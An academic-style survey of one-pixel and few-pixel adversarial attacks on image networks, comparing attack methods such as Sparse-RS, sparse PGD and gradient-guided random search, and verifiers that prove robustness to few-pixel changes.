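In 2018, Balda and colleagues gave a formula for a one-pixel attack on regression networks. Under an ℓ1 budget of ε, the largest first-order change in the output is ε times the length of the Jacobian's longest column. The best linearised attack changes the input entry corresponding to that column by ε or −ε and leaves the others alone. In a greyscale image, each entry is one pixel. The two signs are equally good to first order, so the attacker can try both.

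For the matrix with rows (5, 1, 2) and (0, 4, −2), the columns have lengths 5, 4.12 and 2.83. With an ℓ1 budget of 1, the attacker changes the first input and moves the output by 5.

The formula leaves out the limits of the pixel range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel with value 0.9 can fall by 0.9 but rise by only 0.1. An attacker who may use the full range should multiply each column's length by the larger of xₖ and 1 − xₖ. This factor is 1 for a black or white pixel and 0.5 for a mid-grey one, so it can change which pixel is best to attack.

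For a classifier, the Jacobian of the margin or the training loss is a single gradient g. Column k has length |gₖ|, so one backward pass gives a score for every pixel.

### Colour pixels as groups of three

An attacker who may change one pixel of a colour image can change its red, green and blue values. Balda and colleagues model this as a single-subset attack. They divide the input entries into groups and let the attacker change every entry in one group by up to ε. For colour images, each group contains the three values of one pixel.

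For a classifier, a pixel's score is the sum of the absolute gradients of its three channels. The attacker picks the pixel with the highest score and changes each channel according to the sign of its gradient. This still takes only one backward pass.

A regression network has many outputs, so the three channels interact. The attacker has to find the signs that make ±j_R ± j_G ± j_B longest, where j_R, j_G and j_B are the Jacobian columns for the pixel's red, green and blue channels. Balda and colleagues apply their greedy sign rule to each pixel and then choose the pixel with the longest resulting vector.

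With only three channels, the attacker can check the sign patterns directly instead of using the greedy rule. There are eight patterns, but reversing all three signs leaves the length unchanged, so only four need checking. If the three columns of the matrix above belonged to one pixel, this check would find the best signs, which the greedy rule misses.

A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels with four candidates each, and these 4,096 candidates take little time to check once the Jacobian is in memory. The number of patterns doubles with every entry added to a group. A 3 × 3 patch of colour pixels has 27 entries and about 67 million patterns up to a global flip, so the greedy rule becomes useful for groups of that size.

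### Finding the longest column without storing the Jacobian

Computing every column of the Jacobian J takes one forward product per input entry, which is 3,072 products for a 32 × 32 colour image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 one. For regression, Balda and colleagues avoid this by using the gradient at a nearby point, offset by a random vector r. To first order, this gradient is 2JᵀJr. Its entry k, 2jₖ · (Jr), depends on the random direction of Jr as well as on the length of column jₖ, so a long column that is nearly perpendicular to Jr gets a low score.

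Random vectors on the output side give a better estimate. Let z be a vector with one independent standard Gaussian entry for each output. One backward pass computes Jᵀz, whose entry k is jₖ · z, where jₖ is column k of J. This entry has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance ‖jₖ‖², so its square equals ‖jₖ‖² on average. A single backward pass therefore gives a rough estimate of every squared column length.

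Averaging over several vectors makes the estimate more precise. The square of jₖ · z has variance 2‖jₖ‖⁴, so after s backward passes the relative standard error is

√(2‖jₖ‖⁴/s) / ‖jₖ‖² = √(2/s).

This is 20% for 50 passes and 10% for 200. The relative error in the length itself is about half as large. Neither error depends on the size of the image or the network. The attacker only has to store a running total for each input entry.

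Among 150,528 columns, several estimates can be expected to exceed their true values by more than four standard errors by chance. The attacker can deal with this by exactly computing the few dozen columns with the highest estimates, using one forward product per column.

The same backward passes work for colour pixels. For each sign pattern, the attacker adds the pixel's three entries of Jᵀz with those signs. The sum is Gaussian, and its variance is the squared length of ±j_R ± j_G ± j_B. Averaging the squared sum over the s passes estimates this variance for each of the four patterns, again with a relative error of √(2/s), and the largest estimate indicates the best attack on that pixel.

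Tsyganov and colleagues' estimator needs a forward and a reverse product for each random vector. Its error depends on the dot products between columns, so the error can be large when many columns point in similar directions. The Gaussian estimate needs only the reverse product and has the same relative error for every Jacobian.

### Trying every pixel

An attacker can also skip the linear approximation and run the network on every candidate. There are too many colours to try them all, but the first-order prediction ‖Jη‖ is convex in the three channel values, so its maximum for any one pixel lies at a corner of the colour cube. The eight corner colours, which have every channel at 0 or 255, are black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan.

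Trying every pixel at every corner colour takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 forward passes for a 32 × 32 image and 8 × 50,176 = 401,408 for a 224 × 224 image. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) point out in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* that a search restricted to such extreme changes should use fewer queries than a full search, because otherwise the full search would be better.

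There is some evidence that colours at the corners of the colour cube work well, although a real network may be most vulnerable to an intermediate colour. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, summarise attacks by Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues on a classifier of breast-cancer tissue. Those attacks could use any colour, and they commonly used yellow, white and black, which are all corner colours.

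The table compares the work needed to choose one pixel. The Gaussian estimate uses 200 random vectors, which gives a standard error of 10% in the squared lengths.

| Method | What the attacker needs | 32 × 32 colour image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | class probabilities | 12,400 to 20,000 forward passes on average | 25,600 on average (227 × 227 pixels) |
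| Every pixel at every corner colour | network outputs | 8,192 forward passes | 401,408 forward passes |
| Gradient of one output | gradients | 1 backward pass | 1 backward pass |
| Every column of the Jacobian | Jacobian products | 3,072 forward products | 150,528 forward products |
| Gaussian estimate of column lengths | Jacobian products | 200 backward passes | 200 backward passes |

On CIFAR-10, differential evolution thus used more queries on average than a complete search over corner colours would need. Its limit of 40,000 queries was nearly five times the number needed for a complete search. One complete search also covers all nine wrong classes, because each query returns the probability of every class, whereas Su and colleagues ran a separate search for each target class. On ImageNet, however, a complete search takes about 16 times as many queries as differential evolution used on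 average.

Gradient-based methods are much faster, but they rely on the linear approximation, which may be inaccurate when a pixel changes by half its range. A compromise is to use the gradient only to choose which pixels to try. Trying 100 pixels at all eight corner colours takes 800 forward passes, whatever the image size. This works only if the gradient ranks a good pixel among the first 100. Later attacks on several pixels tested how reliable such rankings are.

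### Measured success rates

Balda and colleagues tested pixel attacks on their CIFAR-10 autoencoder, again measuring output quality by PSNR. They used the gradient at a random nearby point and repeated the step to change several pixels. The autoencoder was robust to changes in one pixel. The attack on 100 pixels, nearly 10% of the image, damaged the output considerably more than random changes to 100 random pixels. They did not test the longest-column formula in this experiment, so a better choice of pixel might have done more damage.

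The measure of damage also makes it hard for a one-pixel attack to succeed on such a network. If an autoencoder copies its input perfectly and an attacker changes all three channels of one pixel by the full range, the total squared error is 3, spread over 3,072 output values. The mean squared error is then about 0.001, or a PSNR of 30 dB. Changing 100 pixels this way lowers the PSNR to 10 dB, even though the network amplifies nothing. A one-pixel attack can do serious damage by this measure only if the network spreads or amplifies the change.

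Roith and colleagues compared five search methods for attacking classifiers, none of which used the network's gradients, on 1,000 random ImageNet images. Each method could make up to 10,000 queries per image on InceptionV3 and VGG-16, and up to 40,000 on AlexNet. The last column of the table gives the median number of queries in the successful attacks on VGG-16.

| Method | InceptionV3 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | AlexNet (%) | Median queries, VGG-16 |
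|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategy | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1,021 |
| Consensus hopping | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1,251 |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 285 |
| Differential evolution | 7.1 | 11.1 | 15.4 | 386 |
| Single candidate with Cauchy noise | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 24 |

Consensus-based optimisation moves a population towards an average of its members, weighted towards the better ones, and adds random noise. It succeeded about as often as differential evolution and typically needed fewer queries. The method in the last row changes a single candidate by random jumps that are occasionally very large. Its low median is misleading because it succeeded on fewer images, probably the easier ones.

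The natural evolution strategy and consensus hopping did worst. Both use random samples around the current candidate to estimate a gradient with respect to the position and colour of a single altered pixel. Moving the change to another pixel can alter its effect abruptly, so this gradient is little help in choosing where to look next. The poor results are not evidence against attacks based on the Jacobian, which use the gradient with respect to the values of all the pixels at once.

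The success rate of 15.4% on AlexNet is close to the 16% that Su and colleagues obtained on far fewer images. Both figures are lower bounds on the share of vulnerable images. For a 224 × 224 image, 10,000 queries are 2.5% of a complete search over corner colours, and 40,000 are 10%. Only a complete search would show how many vulnerable images the faster methods missed.

Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks from 2017 to early 2026. They report several improvements in speed:

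- RISOPA, which Nam, Kim and colleagues published in 2024, combines gradient ascent with momentum. It ran 57 times as fast as differential evolution, with comparable success on CIFAR-10, but it requires partial access to the model.
- CriPI, a 2021 method by Quan, Nagothu and colleagues, first identifies critical pixels. It ran seven times as fast as differential evolution and took about a minute per image.
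- OPPSLA, which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, automatically writes a small program that decides which pixels to try next. It needed a third as many queries as differential evolution.
- OPA4HR, which Nam, Moon and colleagues published in 2026 for high-resolution images, estimates gradients from finite differences. It reduced the number of queries by about 50.3%.
- AESOP, a 2023 method by Nam and Kil, is an adjustable exhaustive search that runs in parallel on graphics processors. On MNIST it took about a tenth of the time of a full search and had a detection rate above 99%.

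These gains cannot be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different networks, images and baselines, as Morshed and colleagues warn. Some success rates in the review also need correcting or qualifying. CriPI's success rate on CIFAR-10 is given as 83% in the text, but the comparison table shows that this rate is for five-pixel attacks. The original attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 is given as 68%, but this is the rate for the Kaggle images. The rates on the original test set were 22.6% to 35.2%.

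Morshed and colleagues consider one-pixel attacks more useful for diagnosing networks than as a practical threat. Sensor noise, image compression and resizing can remove the effect of a single altered pixel before the image reaches the network. Nearly all the evidence comes from convolutional networks. None of the 32 studies measured whether vision transformers, which process an image as patches, are more or less vulnerable.

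## Few-pixel attacks on large images since 2019

Searches by Roith and colleagues showed that changing one pixel rarely fools a classifier of large photographs. Changing fifty pixels, about 0.1% of a 224 × 224 image, is nearly always enough. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses a random search over sets of 50 pixels, which leaves VGG-16 misclassifying 98.2% of images. Later attacks use the gradient to guide the search. The newest, from November 2026, comes with measurements of how well a gradient predicts the effect of changing a whole pixel. For small images, verifiers can also prove that no change to a few pixels will fool the classifier.

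### Why k pixels are harder than one

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 10¹⁷⁰ different sets of 50 pixels. An attacker would not need to search these sets if the classifier's margin over the best wrong class were an exactly linear function of the input. Each pixel would then have one best colour and a fixed contribution, regardless of the other pixels, so the attacker could use one backward pass to rank the pixels by contribution and then change the top k.

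With many outputs, the longest-column formula still finds the best single input to change, but sorting the columns by length and taking the top k does not always give the best k inputs, even for a linear network. Take the matrix with rows (5, 1, 2) and (0, 4, −2) again, and let the attacker change two inputs by up to 1 each. The first and second columns are the longest, and changing those inputs gives a squared output change of at most 25 + 17 + 2 × 5 = 52. Changing the first and third inputs gives up to 25 + 8 + 2 × 10 = 53.

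Classifiers are hard to attack this way because the network is nonlinear. The attacker moves each chosen pixel by up to its full range, and each change alters the gradient at all the others. Standard gradient methods also fit the constraint badly because the set of allowed changes is not convex. The average of two k-pixel changes can alter 2k pixels. PGD₀, a version of PGD that Croce and Hein published in 2019, takes a step that changes every pixel and then undoes all but k of the changes. It tends to get stuck in local optima.

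### From saliency maps to random swaps

The earliest few-pixel attacks relied on the linear approximation. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2016, repeatedly uses the Jacobian to rank pixels and changes the highest-ranked ones. SparseFool, from 2019, approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and searches for the fewest changes that move the image across it.

Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients at all. It needs only the network's class scores.

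1. Choose k random pixels and give each a random corner colour.
2. Swap some of the chosen pixels for the same number of random pixels outside the set, and give the new ones random corner colours.
3. Run the network on the new image. Keep the swap if the loss improves, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

Croce and colleagues compared it with other attacks on 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the share of images the network got wrong after each attack, including those it already got wrong. Some attacks count changed colour values instead of pixels, which is a tighter limit because each pixel has three values.

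| Attack | May change | Uses gradients | VGG-16 (%) | ResNet50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA variant | 50 pixels | yes | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| JSMA variant, gradient estimated from queries | 50 pixels | no | 49.6 | 44.8 |
| PGD₀ | 50 pixels | yes | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| CornerSearch | 50 pixels | no | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| Sparse-RS | 50 pixels | no | 98.2 | 95.8 |
| SparseFool | 50 colour values | yes | 43.6 | 42.0 |
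| Sparse-RS | 50 colour values | no | 92.8 | 88.8 |

Sparse-RS used at most 10,000 queries per image, while CornerSearch was allowed up to 600,000 and ran on only 100 images. The first phase of CornerSearch takes eight queries per pixel, or 401,408 at this image size, as many as a complete one-pixel search over corner colours. By changing 150 pixels, Sparse-RS made VGG-16 misclassify every image it had classified correctly, with a median of 25 queries.

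The JSMA variant did better with a rough estimate of the gradient than with the gradient itself. This may be because the pixels ranked highest by gradient are poor choices, and errors in the estimate steer the attack away from them.

Random swaps work because the attacker doesn't need the best k pixels, only k good ones. For a linear model with d binary inputs, Croce and colleagues prove that swapping one input at a time finds k of the m best inputs after fewer than

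(d − k) k (ln k + 2)/(m − k)

queries on average. With d = 150,528 and k = 50, reaching a set drawn entirely from the best 15,000 inputs takes fewer than 3,000 queries. Measuring every input's weight first would take about 150,000.

### Gradient attacks and the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) made gradient steps work better by separating the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. The attack stores a possible colour change and a score for every pixel, and applies the changes only at the k pixels with the highest scores. At each step, it updates the colour changes by the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, and moves the scores along their own gradient. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

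The attack has two variants. The projected variant updates the colours of only the k chosen pixels. The unprojected variant updates the colours of all pixels, weighted by their scores, so a pixel may already have a useful colour when it enters the chosen set. Neither variant is better on every network.

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected variant, then the projected one, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. Each attack runs only on images the earlier ones failed to break. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) calls this ensemble the most powerful sparse attack.

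Zhong and Liu's results on CIFAR-10 show how evaluating a network with a single attack can overstate its robustness. They report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With k = 20, one network trained against PGD₀ had a robust accuracy of 56.0% under PGD₀ but only 2.4% under the ensemble. Zhong and Liu's own most robust network, trained against sparse PGD, had at least 81.7% under both variants of that attack and 61.7% under the ensemble. Training had made both networks much more resistant to one kind of attack than to few-pixel changes in general.

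*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) minimises the number of changes instead of fixing it in advance. Counting nonzero entries gives no useful gradient, so the attack replaces the count with the smooth sum of ηᵢ²/(ηᵢ² + σ) over all entries ηᵢ of the perturbation. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack alternates between lowering the margin until the image is misclassified and lowering this sum. The sum counts colour values, so on colour images the attack doesn't directly minimise the number of changed pixels.

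*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) goes through the pixels one at a time, in order of their gradients at the original image. At each pixel it tries all eight combinations of extreme channel values and keeps the best. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, and the loss never gets worse. The ranking can come from a substitute network, so the attacker doesn't need the target's gradients. Wang, Chang and colleagues argue that repeated passes come close to the best possible perturbation. But if the attacker may change only k pixels, the initial ranking has to be right, because the method never revises it.

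### How well the gradient predicts a whole-pixel change

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats all these attacks as local searches. Each one proposes a new set of pixels and colours, then accepts or rejects it. Sparse PGD uses the gradient to propose and accepts every step, while Sparse-RS proposes at random and accepts only improvements. A better attack might use the gradient to propose and accept only improvements, if the gradient is reliable enough to help.

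A short calculation bounds its error. Let g be the gradient of the margin at one pixel, and let v be the change to that pixel's C colour channels. The first-order prediction is that the margin changes by g · v. Suppose the gradient at the pixel changes by at most λ times the distance the pixel moves. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient has then changed by at most λt‖v‖. Adding up the resulting error over the whole move gives

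|true change − g · v| ≤ λ‖v‖² ∫₀¹ t dt = λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ λC/2.

The last step holds because no channel can move by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C. For a colour image the bound is 1.5λ. Predictions for smaller moves would be more accurate, but a few-pixel attack needs large ones.

A change is therefore certain to lower the margin if the predicted reduction exceeds λC/2. The predictions are certain to rank two pixels correctly if they differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. Nobody has measured λ for these networks, and the gradient of a ReLU network can jump, so the bound shows how predictions can fail but not how often they do.

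The 2026 experiments measured this directly by stopping a search on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks after about 100 or 1,000 steps and comparing the predicted effects of adding or removing pixels with the true ones. The table gives the later measurements. Its middle column shows how often the signs of the gradient give the best of a pixel's eight corner colours, which a random guess would do 12.5% of the time.

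| Networks | Predicted and true effect of adding a pixel (correlation) | Best corner colour (%) | Predicted and true effect of removing a pixel (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 26 to 36 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | −0.09 | 23 | 0.14 |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse PGD | −0.29 and −0.13 | 13 and 11 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
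| Four robust ImageNet networks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 15 to 23 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Standard ImageNet network | −0.21 | 21 | 0.43 |

Even a correlation of 0.28 means the prediction accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the true effect. The predicted signs are more useful, since they are correct more often than chance on every network except the two trained against sparse PGD. On ImageNet, the gradient helps little in choosing which pixel to add, but it helps a good deal in choosing which of the changed pixels to restore.

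These figures are relevant to attacks that use the gradient to shortlist pixels and then try each one. On two robust ImageNet networks, under the linear approximation, changing one of the top 0.1% of unchanged pixels (about 50 pixels) should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. It actually raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05, a worse result than the average for the lowest-ranked pixels. The linear approximation was least accurate for the pixels with the steepest gradients. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, changing the top-ranked pixels did lower the margin, but by no more than a fifth of the predicted amount.

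The measurements come from images on which the search had not yet succeeded after changing k pixels. A shortlist may work better for choosing the first pixel to change in an unmodified image.

### Gradient-guided random search

The resulting attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), relies more on the gradient where measurements showed it to be more reliable. The attack starts from k random pixels with random values, and each step then goes as follows.

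1. Score every unchanged pixel by the largest reduction in the margin that the gradient predicts for it, summed over the colour channels. Score every changed pixel by how much the gradient says it currently contributes to the attack.
2. Decide how many pixels q to swap. This number starts at 80% of k and halves at fixed points, down to one.
3. Draw q unchanged pixels at random, with probability proportional to exp(z/4), where z is the pixel's score in standard deviations from the mean.
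4. Draw q changed pixels to restore to their original colours, with probability proportional to exp(z). Here a high z means a small contribution.
5. Give each new pixel the corner colour that the gradient's signs indicate.
6. Run the network on the result and compute the new gradient. Keep the swap only if the true margin falls.
7. If the swap fails, put all the pixels it involved on a list and propose none of them again until some swap succeeds. Clear the list early if too few pixels remain.

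The attack stops when the network misclassifies the image or after a set number of steps. While the margin is large, the attack computes the gradient from the cross-entropy loss instead of the margin, but it always uses the margin to decide whether to keep a swap.

The divisor in the exponent, called the temperature, controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. A pixel one standard deviation above the mean is 1.28 times as likely to enter the set as an average pixel at a temperature of 4, and 2.72 times as likely at a temperature of 1. Scores on robust ImageNet networks contain extreme outliers, so even at a temperature of 2, pixels are drawn from only one to three of the 50,126 candidates. The higher temperature for additions avoids this.

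A higher temperature also limits the harm from a misleading ranking. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution and the helpful pixels score one standard deviation below average, a draw at a temperature of 4 still finds improvements at least exp(−1/4 − 1/32) ≈ 75% as often as a uniform draw. At a temperature of 1, this lower bound falls to 22%.

Checking the true margin matters even more. Consider a 1,024-pixel image with 50 helpful pixels, where the attacker may change 20 and needs ten helpful ones among them. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every step, each set it tries has at most about one chance in 70 million of succeeding. If the attack keeps only improvements, it accumulates helpful pixels one by one. With j helpful pixels in the set, a random swap improves it with probability

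(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004.

The first improvement takes about 20 swaps on average and the tenth about 45. All ten take about 300.

### Results against the ensemble

The tests covered 18 main settings. Thirteen were on CIFAR-10, with k = 5 or 10 for the standard network and k = 20 for the others, and five were on ImageNet with k = 50. Every attack ran for up to 10,000 steps on images not used to tune GRS. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for some of these settings, plus one with k = 100. The sparse PGD column shows the better of its two variants, and the first column identifies each network by its first author.

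| Network | k | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | σ-zero | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 23.3 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust network trained against sparse PGD | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
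| ImageNet, standard ResNet50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet50 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | not tested | not tested |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet50 | 50 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 34.1 |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 58.6 |

In 17 of the 18 main settings, GRS did at least as well as the best single member of the ensemble and was stronger than the whole ensemble or within one point of it. It was significantly stronger in eight of these settings and not significantly different in nine. The exception was the Sehwag network, where GRS failed to break 6.4% of images and the ensemble failed to break 4.7%. An earlier version of GRS failed on 5.6% there, even with 23,000 steps.

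GRS also lost on the standard ImageNet network with k = 100, where the ensemble broke every image that GRS broke and six more. With k = 50 on the same network, GRS lost significantly for one of three random seeds. On the Salman ResNet50 with k = 20, GRS was 1.2 points behind the ensemble, but the difference was not significant.

The comparison with σ-zero and GreedyPixel is less fair, because σ-zero doesn't aim for a given number of pixels and GreedyPixel could use only the k pixels that ranked highest at the start. GreedyPixel's weak results fit the finding that this ranking is unreliable.

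If a forward pass counts as one unit of computation and a backward pass as two, GRS uses three units per step. A full run of the ensemble uses seven, three for each variant of sparse PGD and one for Sparse-RS. On one graphics card, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the three members of the ensemble took 527 to 699 seconds, 3.7 to 5.0 times as long.

The saving in ordinary use is smaller, because the timing adds up full runs of each member on all images, whereas the ensemble skips images it has already broken. On the Gowal network, the first attack leaves only 15.7% of images for the other two. The official code for Sparse-RS is also slow, taking 277 to 423 seconds. That is longer than a run of sparse PGD, although Sparse-RS needs a third of the computation by the unit count.

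Making GRS accept every step raised the share of images it failed to break by 11.5 to 29.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. Removing or replacing other parts of GRS raised that share much less. On CIFAR-10, random corner colours added 0.9 to 2.5 points and uniform draws added 0.5 to 1.3 points, both measured on the earlier version of GRS. Dropping the list of recent proposals added 4.0 points on the most robust network and 1.1 to 2.0 points on three ImageNet networks. Removing the gradient added 1.3 to 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 but cut the computation per step by two thirds.

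On the most robust network trained against sparse PGD, the gradient's predictions were worse than having none, by every measurement of single changes. GRS still beat Sparse-RS on that network by 3.4 points, and it remains unexplained why using the gradient contributed to the gain.

### Proving that no few-pixel change succeeds

When an attack fails, a change that fools the network may still exist. An exact verifier either finds such a change or proves that none exists. For a 28 × 28 image, the proof must cover 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of pixels if four pixels can change and 2.4 × 10¹² if five can, and each pixel can take infinitely many values.

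Calzone, a verifier that Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, checks larger blocks of pixels instead of checking each set of k pixels separately. If no change to a block of 30 pixels can fool the network, then no change to any four of those pixels can either. Calzone chooses the blocks so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one of them, which makes the collection a covering design. With seven points, for example, the seven blocks 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367 contain all 21 pairs, so seven checks replace 21.

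A fast verifier called GPUPoly bounds the network's outputs from above and below with linear functions. If the bounds are too loose to prove a block safe, Calzone splits it into smaller blocks. When a block has only k pixels left, an exact but slow solver checks it. With five pixels, Calzone often failed to finish within five hours.

Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, found much smaller coverings. Their verifier, CoVerD, starts with a very efficient covering from finite geometry that has too many points, then deletes points until there is one for each pixel in the image. In one run on an MNIST image with k = 4, the original covering had 292,561 points and the same number of blocks, each with 12,720 points. Keeping 784 random points left blocks of about 34 pixels on average. The image has about 53,000 times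 as many sets of four pixels as the covering has blocks.

The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics cards. Larger blocks would have meant fewer checks but more failures. GPUPoly proved 94% of sampled blocks of 34 pixels safe, but only 66% of those with 41. CoVerD estimates this trade-off by sampling before it chooses a covering. On average, it was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at proving robustness to four-pixel attacks and 5.1 times as fast for five pixels. It also proved some images robust to six-pixel attacks within 42 minutes.

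Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, improved the bounds for each block with the same sorting that solves the attacker's linear problem. For example, the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ equals 3.95 at the point (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and each input may range from −1 to 1. Changing only the first, second or third input can lower the value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively. If only two inputs may change, the exact minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. GPUPoly's usual method lets all three change and gives −12. An ℓ1-like budget of two full changes gives −19.15, because the whole budget can go to the third input, moving it beyond its permitted range.

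Using this bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests. The bound is rarely enough without the division into blocks. For a single changed pixel, the bound alone verified 94 of 97 robust images on a fully connected MNIST network, but none of 94 on the largest convolutional MNIST network and none on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10.

The same experiment gives exact figures for one-pixel attacks, using results from Calzone. A CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD classified 70 of 100 images correctly, and 61 of those withstood every possible change to one pixel. The other nine, 13% of the 70, were vulnerable.

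The fastest verifier is FocusBranch (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026). CoVerD requires all the changed pixels to lie inside a block, but FocusBranch can also handle cases in which only some of them do. For k = 5, it might try to prove that no attack that includes one particular pixel succeeds, whatever the other four are. Proving this for each of the 784 pixels covers all 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five. Where a proof fails, FocusBranch fixes a second pixel or divides that group of attacks. It first samples a few cases to decide how many pixels to fix at the start.

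Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks, nearly all for greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. For most of the networks, they set a limit of 30 minutes per image. They left out images with a known attack. The table counts an image once for each network.

| Pixels changed | Sets in a 28 × 28 image | Images with no known attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 954 | 952 (99.8%) |
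| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 849 | 839 (98.8%) |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 740 | 641 (86.6%) |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 646 | 367 (56.8%) |

At five pixels, successful proofs took 75 seconds on average for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones. CoVerD with the improved bound verified 375 of the same 740 images, and the original CoVerD verified 100. On CIFAR-10, FocusBranch ran only with three pixels and verified four of five images, in about five minutes each.

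These proofs also limit how many vulnerable images an attack could have missed. Deng and colleagues first used σ-zero to find vulnerable greyscale images. It broke 209 with four pixels, and the verifier proved all but ten of the others robust, so σ-zero had found at least 95% of the vulnerable images. σ-zero counts colour values instead of pixels, but the two counts are the same for greyscale images.

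No such check exists for ImageNet. A 224 × 224 image has 2.1 × 10¹³ sets of three pixels, nearly nine times as many as a 28 × 28 image has sets of five, and the linear bounds become looser in larger networks. Attacks on large images can therefore only be compared with one another. On the XCiT transformer with k = 50, GRS failed on 26.4% of images, but GRS and the ensemble both failed on only 23.4%, so GRS missed vulnerabilities in at least 3% of the images.

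## Since 2018: faster semidefinite solvers and exact computation

When an attacker may change every pixel, no efficient method can guarantee a better bound on the first-order damage than the semidefinite program, unless P = NP. Solver speed therefore limits the size of image anyone can check. Solvers are much faster than the n⁶ estimate suggests. A standard solver needs about a minute for 1,000 inputs, and low-rank solvers have handled sparse programs of the same form with n above 100 million. Solving the program looks feasible for a network with 150,528 inputs, although it would take far longer than sign iteration.

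### How a standard solver scales

Awasthi and colleagues timed MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, on dense matrices G = AAᵀ, where A has random Gaussian entries. On one core of a tablet computer, it took 8.4 seconds for n = 500, 67 seconds for n = 1,000 and 93 minutes for n = 4,500. Making n nine times larger multiplied the time by 661, close to the factor of 729 for cubic growth and far below the 531,441 for growth as n⁶. This agrees with the earlier estimate for a solver that exploits the program's structure.

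At this rate, a 784-pixel MNIST image takes about half a minute instead of six hours, and a 32 × 32 colour image takes about 25 minutes instead of two and a half years. Each image needs its own semidefinite program, so attacking all 10,000 MNIST test images would still take almost four days on that one core.

### Multiplicative weights

Awasthi and colleagues designed an algorithm to certify the ∞→2 norm faster. The relaxation has n constraints, Xₖₖ ≤ 1 for each input k. The algorithm merges these into one weighted constraint, solves the easier problem, and raises the weights of the constraints that the solution violates.

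1. Set every weight αₖ to 1.
2. Mix in a little of the starting weights: α̃ₖ = (1 − δ)αₖ + δ, where δ is the accuracy parameter.
3. Divide each entry Gᵢⱼ by √(α̃ᵢα̃ⱼ). Compute the largest eigenvalue λ of the resulting matrix and its unit eigenvector u.
4. Record nλ as an upper bound on the squared norm.
5. Let vₖ = uₖ√(n/α̃ₖ). Multiply each αₖ by exp((δ/ρ)(vₖ² − 1)), where ρ controls the step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to n.
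6. Return to step 2, and keep the smallest bound found.

The matrix vvᵀ solves the problem with the single merged constraint. If vₖ² exceeds 1, the matrix violates the original constraint for input k, so the weight on that constraint goes up. The average of vvᵀ over all rounds approaches a solution of the full program.

Every round gives a valid bound, so the user can stop early. By the definition of λ, the numbers yₖ = λα̃ₖ satisfy the dual constraint that diag(y) − G has no negative eigenvalue, and their sum, nλ, is the bound. In the first round the weights are equal, so the bound is n times the largest eigenvalue of G.

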